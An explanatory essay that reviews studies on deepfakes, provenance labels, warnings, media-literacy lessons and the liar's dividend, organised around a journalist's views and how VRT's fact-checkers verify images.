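Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, gave 595 people in the US and Britain a mock Twitter feed with nine images and videos. Participants rated their trust in each item and their belief in its claim on five-point scales, then did so again after the researchers added an icon that opened a provenance panel. When the panel showed that a deceptive picture combined several images, trust fell by about 0.7 points and belief in the false claim by 0.8 to 0.9. Results were mixed for items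 that were not composites, which included two genuine recordings with misleading claims. People may therefore make little use of provenance records to spot misdescribed footage.

The records also did harm by lowering trust in genuine news. Feng and colleagues showed the same genuine article to some participants with a normal record and to others with one marked "invalid". Trust dropped by 1.13 points more in the second group. On another genuine article, the label "incomplete" lowered trust by about half a point, although a record becomes incomplete whenever someone edits a file with software that doesn't support the standard. People mistook a fault in the record for a fault in the picture. Indicator found that records are often patchy, so a badly designed display could hurt honest newsrooms more than having no display.

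The participants had seen an illustrated guide to the icon before the second round, and a couple said they would not have noticed the icon without the guide. This supports Van de Weghe a little, though not for the reason he gave, since people who overlook an icon are inattentive, whatever they believe about the clip.

Trattner, Forstner and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, published in 2026 as *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*. They showed previews of news articles to 6,114 people in the US, Britain and Norway. Compared with previews that had no label, those with only the Content Credentials logo raised trust in the news outlet by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Adding the image's source and date to the logo raised trust by 0.29 points over no label, and a full account that included edits and verification raised it by 0.50. The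 logo alone made no difference to Americans.

The researchers displayed the details under the picture, so nobody had to click. On a real platform, many people would see only the logo, which had the smallest effect. The study therefore shows that people respond to provenance information in front of them, but it did not test whether they would look for it. All the images were genuine, so the study measured trust rather than the ability to tell real from fake. The labels helped less trusted outlets such as The Sun slightly more than the BBC and other trusted ones.

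### Does agreement switch off doubt?

Van de Weghe blamed confirmation bias for people's failure to check. Rubina Madan Fillion of The Intercept made much the same argument in Nieman Lab's *Fighting the reality of deepfakes* (December 2018), writing that people are inclined to share a fake that conforms to their worldview.

There is good evidence for a related bias. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) asked people for their median guess about a politically charged fact, such as a crime figure, so that they thought the true number was equally likely to be higher or lower. He then sent them a message that their guess was too high or too low, and asked whether the source was truthful. A perfectly rational person would learn nothing about the source from this message, because a truthful source and a lying one were equally likely to send it. But people's judgements leaned towards the messages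 that suited their politics, on topics including immigration, climate change and gun laws.

Strictly speaking, this is motivated reasoning, in which people favour what they would like to be true. Thaler designed the study so that the two messages fit existing beliefs equally well. It is therefore better evidence for Bowers, Hwang and Zittrain's claim that people accept conspiracy theories because they want them to be true than for confirmation bias in Van de Weghe's sense. Van de Weghe's examples would usually involve both motivated reasoning and confirmation bias. The messages were also about statistics, and people might respond differently to a video.

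People seem slightly more likely to believe a deepfake when they agree with its message. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) review the earlier studies in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*. In one, by Barari and colleagues, almost half the participants found deepfakes credible. They found the videos more credible when these matched their politics, but opponents of the politician shown found them only slightly more credible than other people did. In another, by Hameleers, people strongly opposed to immigration were more likely to believe disinformation about it, while a general right-wing outlook made no such difference.

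Tenhundfeld and colleagues then tested how well people remember whether a clip was labeled real or fake. They showed 204 people about fifty short clips of President Biden, each labeled as real or a deepfake in the text below it. The participants' average age was about 22. They later saw a list of statements and had to recall which kind of clip each came from. They answered correctly for about 94 percent of the statements from deepfakes and 84 percent of those from real clips. Republicans and people who disliked Biden were better than others at remembering which clips were real. The researchers suggest that people pay closer attention to a speaker they distrust.

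That counts against the strongest reading of Van de Weghe's argument, because the people most likely to welcome an embarrassing fake of Biden were the best at remembering the labels. But every participant had a label under every clip, so the study has no unlabeled group for comparison and can't show how much the labels helped. Participants also knew that the researchers wanted them to watch. And some may have remembered that a clip was fake but still accepted its message.

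None of these studies tests his exact claim that people are less likely to look up a clip's origin when they agree with it. A researcher could test it by putting the same closed icon on clips that viewers agree with and clips they disagree with, then comparing how often they open it. Trattner and colleagues did find that political leaning made no difference to the effect of their labels, but most of their articles were about neutral topics in business and finance, where there was little to agree or disagree with.

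### Checking on the audience's behalf

A provenance record can be useful even if no viewer opens it. The European Broadcasting Union's news pilot gives information about the origin of images to journalists first and to the public only later, according to EBU (2024). Sony lets news organisations send a link so that others can inspect a picture's record. Editors who want a story to be true are open to bias too, but the software checks the signature the same way whatever they hope to find. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues for using provenance records this way, with priority for newsrooms, courts, election offices and other institutions where authenticity matters most.

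Platforms could check signatures on every upload and display the result without users having to click. Young and colleagues want to show the public only high-confidence results and leave the doubtful ones to forensic investigators, which should avoid some of the damage that Feng and colleagues found. But showing everyone labels can also do harm. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which AI labels lowered trust in headlines, even true ones, because readers assumed AI had written the whole article.

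Van de Weghe's objection is therefore strongest against the tool he described himself, which requires viewers to distrust a clip first and then look "under the hood". It is weak against a newsroom that checks signatures before publishing, and somewhat stronger against a label that everyone sees. It also applies when a clip has no record, because editors and platforms then have no signature to check, and viewers who like the clip have little reason to look for other evidence.

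Visible labels have another limit, which Van de Weghe did not mention. Tenhundfeld and colleagues cite research in which deepfakes made people think worse of a politician even when they did not find the video credible.

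## Distrust, education and newsroom training

Van de Weghe did not expect tools to be enough, so he also wanted people to change their approach. "Distrust should become the basis of the way we look at online content," he told nexxworks, since any of it could be fake. He agreed that teaching critical thinking in schools could be a big help, and thought pupils should learn about AI in general, including its good sides. He wanted professionals to have training material, which was his project at Stanford, and broadcasters to cooperate more closely.

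### In schools and newsrooms

When he gave the interview, VRT was already making EDUbox, a free set of teaching materials for secondary schools with a separate box for each theme. In the box on AI, pupils can play with neural networks and facial recognition. In *EDUbox VRT*, the member of parliament Vandromme (2024) asked the Flemish media minister how widely schools used the boxes, and the minister replied with figures from VRT. VRT had updated its fake-news box to cover deepfakes in May 2023, and it estimated that a popular box reaches between 20,000 and 40,000 young people. Visits to the fake-news box's website rose from 2,298 in one school year to 10,865 in the next, but VRT got the second figure by adding 2,298 to 8,567, so it may have counted the first year's visits twice.

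The 188 teachers who completed VRT's survey in 2023–24 gave the boxes an average of 4.01 out of 5, and 89 percent agreed that the boxes helped pupils understand the world better. The teachers liked the material, but nobody had tested whether it made pupils any better at telling a fake from a real recording.

Van de Weghe's main effort at cooperation was the workshop he led for the European Broadcasting Union on 25 March 2020, which moved online because of the pandemic. According to EBU, the participants included the BBC, Canada's CBC, Al Jazeera, the Dutch and Swiss broadcasters NPO and RTS, the news agency AFP, and WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video. They gave 13 short presentations and agreed on what they lacked:

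- training resources for both editorial and technical work
- a repository of tools
- metrics for testing and validation

They also wanted to keep sharing best practices, and potentially code and data. The request for metrics was a good one, because detectors' scores later turned out to depend heavily on the test material.

The EBU planned the workshop as the first of a quarterly series. Some participants later built things of the kind it called for, though not necessarily because of it. By 2025 WITNESS was running a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force that connects journalists with forensic experts, according to re:publica's *#rp25 speaker Sam Gregory* (2025). This resembles the hotline Bowers, Hwang and Zittrain had proposed, but WITNESS had started its deepfakes programme in 2018, well before the workshop. Vizoso, Vaz-Álvarez and López-García, in *Fighting Deepfakes*, found that the Wall Street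 Journal, the Washington Post and Reuters concentrated on training their journalists, while Google, Facebook and Twitter tended to fund detection research.

### Hancock's worry

Jeff Hancock, the Stanford researcher who was so troubled by the Acosta clip, told Béchard that deceptive AI might "muddy the water", and that the lasting harm would be growing scepticism towards all media. Discrediting journalism, he said, is the first rule in the authoritarian handbook. If he is right, Van de Weghe's advice to distrust everything online adds to the harm that forgers do.

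To test this, researchers have to separate two possible effects of a warning. It can make people better at telling fakes from real recordings, or it can simply make them call more recordings fake. Suppose a viewer calls 50 percent of fakes and 20 percent of real clips fake, and after a warning these figures rise to 60 and 30 percent. She catches more fakes but is no better at telling them from real clips. Signal detection theory measures this ability as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of fakes she calls fake, F is the share of real clips she calls fake, and z converts each share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. Her d′ falls from 0.84 to 0.78 after the warning.

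Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found much the same pattern in real people. In their first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor posing as a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. About half saw the real recording and the rest saw a deepfake version. Half of each group also saw a warning above the clip that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. On a seven-point scale, the warning raised the belief that the clip was fake by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real recording, a difference that was not statistically significant.

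The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which the Republican Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose. The warning raised the share of participants who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24 to 35 percent, and lowered the share who said that Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14 percentage points. So it gave some people a false belief about Romney's record. The warning was alarming and appeared directly above the clip, so a news item read the week before would probably have less effect.

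More recent work supports this. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested explainer videos on 897 Canadian adults. The videos showed how people can use ChatGPT and Midjourney to make political disinformation or art. Afterwards, participants were more inclined to call online news false, but signal detection analysis showed no improvement in their ability to tell true news from false. AlgoSoc's *Not Just Fake News* (2026) also cites experimental and field studies in which seeing deepfakes lowered people's trust in genuine news.

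The experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* gave slightly more favourable results for general warnings. Participants watched a deepfake of someone apparently admitting guilt. A general warning that deepfakes exist did not make them more likely to think the video was one, but it did make them less sure of the person's guilt. That doubt is useful when a confession is fake but would be harmful if it were real, and a general warning doesn't help viewers tell which it is. A specific warning that the video was fake helped people recognise it as a deepfake, yet the video still influenced even those who believed the warning.

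Blanket distrust also weakens specific warnings. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found that a warning label did not enable viewers to spot the irregularities themselves, so the label may work only if they trust whoever issued it. Someone who distrusts everything online has no particular reason to trust the label.

### Lessons with examples

Practical instruction does better than general warnings. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025) compared specific tips on spotting AI-generated images with general media-literacy tips and with no tips, and found that the specific tips improved discernment. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) compared five short lessons. The final analysis included 1,112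 Americans, who each judged ten deepfake images and five real ones.

People without a lesson recognised 61 percent of the deepfakes. Written tips about common errors, such as missing fingers or inconsistent lighting, raised this to 69 percent, and the same tips with example pictures raised it to 74 percent. A game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work made no significant difference. The result for the explanation is weak evidence against Van de Weghe's view that teaching pupils about AI in general was crucial, but the explanation was a single paragraph, and a full EDUbox lesson might do more.

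Geissler and colleagues conclude that the lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their main study is too imprecise to establish this. People who saw the illustrated tips recognised 80 percent of the real images, against 84 percent without a lesson, and given the statistical uncertainty, the loss could be as large as nine points. A small loss matters because most images people see are real. In a feed of 1,000 images that includes 20 deepfakes, at the rates in the main study, the illustrated tips would help a person catch two or three more deepfakes but would also lead them to doubt 39 more real images.

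A second, preregistered study with 561 people was more encouraging. Illustrated tips raised recognition of deepfakes from 68 to 81 percent, with almost no change for real images. On the same imaginary feed, people would catch two or three more deepfakes and doubt roughly two more real images. The game, however, lowered recognition of real images from 83 to 75 percent. After two weeks, the advantage of the illustrated tips was no longer significant in the main study but remained significant in the second.

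Tips about missing fingers will also go out of date as generators stop making such mistakes. EDMO BELUX's *When images create doubt* describes a different approach by media educators in Belgium. It draws on the sociologist Florian Dauphin, who argues that real images taken out of context are more effective and widespread than deepfakes. Pupils should therefore learn to ask where an image comes from, why it is circulating and who benefits. These questions apply to old photographs as well as new fakes, and better generators don't make them obsolete. The approach still needs a test like the one Geissler and colleagues ran.

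### Calling real evidence fake

Hancock was concerned with the public's general mood, while the liar's dividend is the benefit to one person who wants to escape one piece of evidence. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched one of four real scandals involving politicians. Some then saw a reply in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in the other, the politician blamed opponents.

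Both replies worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with no reply. In the first experiment, the share of people who would not support the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable. Claiming misinformation also helped the politician more than apologising did.

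The replies mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests found a gain, for the reply that blamed opponents, just after the 2022 elections. It is reassuring that people still believed what they saw, but the experiments date from 2021 and 2022. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 percent between the first experiment and the fourth, and video generators have improved greatly since. A politician who made the same claim today might well have more success.

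The false claims did not lower trust in the media, which is some evidence against Hancock's view. But only 23 to 33 percent of participants who saw no such claim trusted the media, so there was little trust to lose. Schiff and colleagues also tested only the effect of a single claim, rather than years of such claims.

Politicians were using this defence before deepfakes were well known. In 2017 the Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos". The American mayor Jim Fouts called recordings of his offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine. AI makes such denials more plausible. In January 2021, some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that the video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake, even though he had shared it himself.

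The defence can also fail badly. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that an authentic leaked recording of him and two other political figures was AI-generated. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, analysed 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement on X and found that 91 percent expressed distrust of it and 2 percent expressed belief. Many people argued that AI could not yet produce overlapping voices and inside jokes, which was reasonable in 2023 but is a poor argument now. Others pointed only to his reputation.

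Mohamed also looked at a fake recording of Sudan's army chief, and most commenters rejected that too. But only about a tenth of the reasons they gave concerned AI, and distrust of the man who posted it was much more common. The public was right both times, partly because people judged the speaker or poster instead of the recording. That approach would have failed if someone they trusted had shared the fake, or if someone they disliked had told the truth.

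### A law against deepfakes

Van de Weghe saw early that doubt could be used politically. The ban proposed in China in April 2019 prompted him to warn that true reports could be passed off as deepfakes. A senior legislator said improper uses of AI harmed national security and the public interest as well as people's rights in their own portraits. Van de Weghe told Béchard that the people at risk of prosecution were journalists and human rights defenders who had made "a sensitive video report based on true facts".

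The ban became part of China's Civil Code, which took effect in January 2021. Article 1019 forbids infringing a person's rights in their likeness by falsifying it with information technology. This is civil law, so the person shown can bring a claim, but a prosecution of the kind he described would need a different law. China's later rules on AI content are broader. According to AlgoSoc, they cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes generated or synthesised with AI. A true report might therefore fall under the rules because its maker had used AI to disguise a source's voice.

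The closest documented case to the one he imagined occurred in Pennsylvania in 2021, when police accused a woman of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping, supposedly to get them thrown off the squad. Forensic experts found no sign of manipulation, and prosecutors later admitted that they could not prove the claim. Ternovski and colleagues recount that the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye". The accusation seems to have been a mistake rather than a plot, but it shows how little evidence an official may need to call a real video fake.

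### Distrust with a reason

Van de Weghe's warning about China is in tension with his call for distrust. A regime that wants to pass off a true report as a deepfake will most easily persuade people who already assume that anything could be fake.

The most charitable reading is that by distrust Van de Weghe meant withholding belief until there is some evidence, not assuming that a clip is false. He said that everything *could* be fake and immediately described ways of checking. Someone who applied this consistently would also withhold belief when the regime calls a video a deepfake, because that claim needs evidence too.

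Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, suggests that whoever presents a video at the International Criminal Court should first give a basic account of its authenticity and origin. An opponent who wants the judges to examine it more closely would then have to give a concrete reason to suspect that particular video. The accused would not have to prove that the video is fake, but saying that deepfakes exist would not be enough.

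Unlike judges, who have months to check a video, ordinary viewers have seconds. The evidence on whether a warning leads them to suspend judgement is mixed. In the Romney experiment, the share who neither agreed nor disagreed that the clip was a deepfake fell from 46 to 41 percent after the warning, while the share who wrongly called it fake rose. In the experiment with the actor's deepfake, the undecided share rose from 32 to 39 percent. Distrust in Van de Weghe's sense still seems a better rule for newsrooms than for viewers, because newsrooms have staff whose job is to finish the checking.

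VRT's fact-checking team verifies images every day. It started in 2020 and had ten journalists in October 2024, when VRT (2024) described a day of its work. To trace a picture's source, fact-checkers can use a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies online. An older copy may expose a false caption or lead to the original footage. To work out where a picture was taken, the team compares buildings and streets with maps and street-level photographs. Few such photographs exist of Gaza, so the journalists look for dashcam videos uploaded to YouTube by drivers.

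To estimate when a picture was taken, the team uses SunCalc, a tool that gives the position of the sun or moon. Shadows in the picture show where the sun was, so if the team knows the place and date, it can work out the rough time. If it already knows the time, it can work out which way the camera was facing. A forger can get any one of these details right, but it is much harder to make them all agree with each other and with what other people filmed.

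These checks also catch real footage with a false caption. They matter even when journalists have a well-preserved original file because, as Dashti notes, a completely synthetic file can have an equally tidy history. The work is slow, and VRT shares some of its larger investigations with other public broadcasters. It worked with Dutch, Finnish and German colleagues to investigate suspected Russian spy ships in the North Sea. Van de Weghe had wanted this kind of cooperation on a different subject.

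In 2024, his colleague Tim Verheyden did not think deepfakes were an immediate threat. "It doesn't bother us too much in Belgium yet," he told VRT, because the models were better at English, and deepfakes in Dutch were still quite easy to detect. He was more concerned about AI-generated text and images, so he seems to have been using "deepfake" mainly for video and voice. He also said it was hard to predict how this would develop. VRT has since reported on Google's video app and on deepfake scam adverts. By the time of the Ghent hospital's warning in 2026, Dutch was probably no longer much protection.
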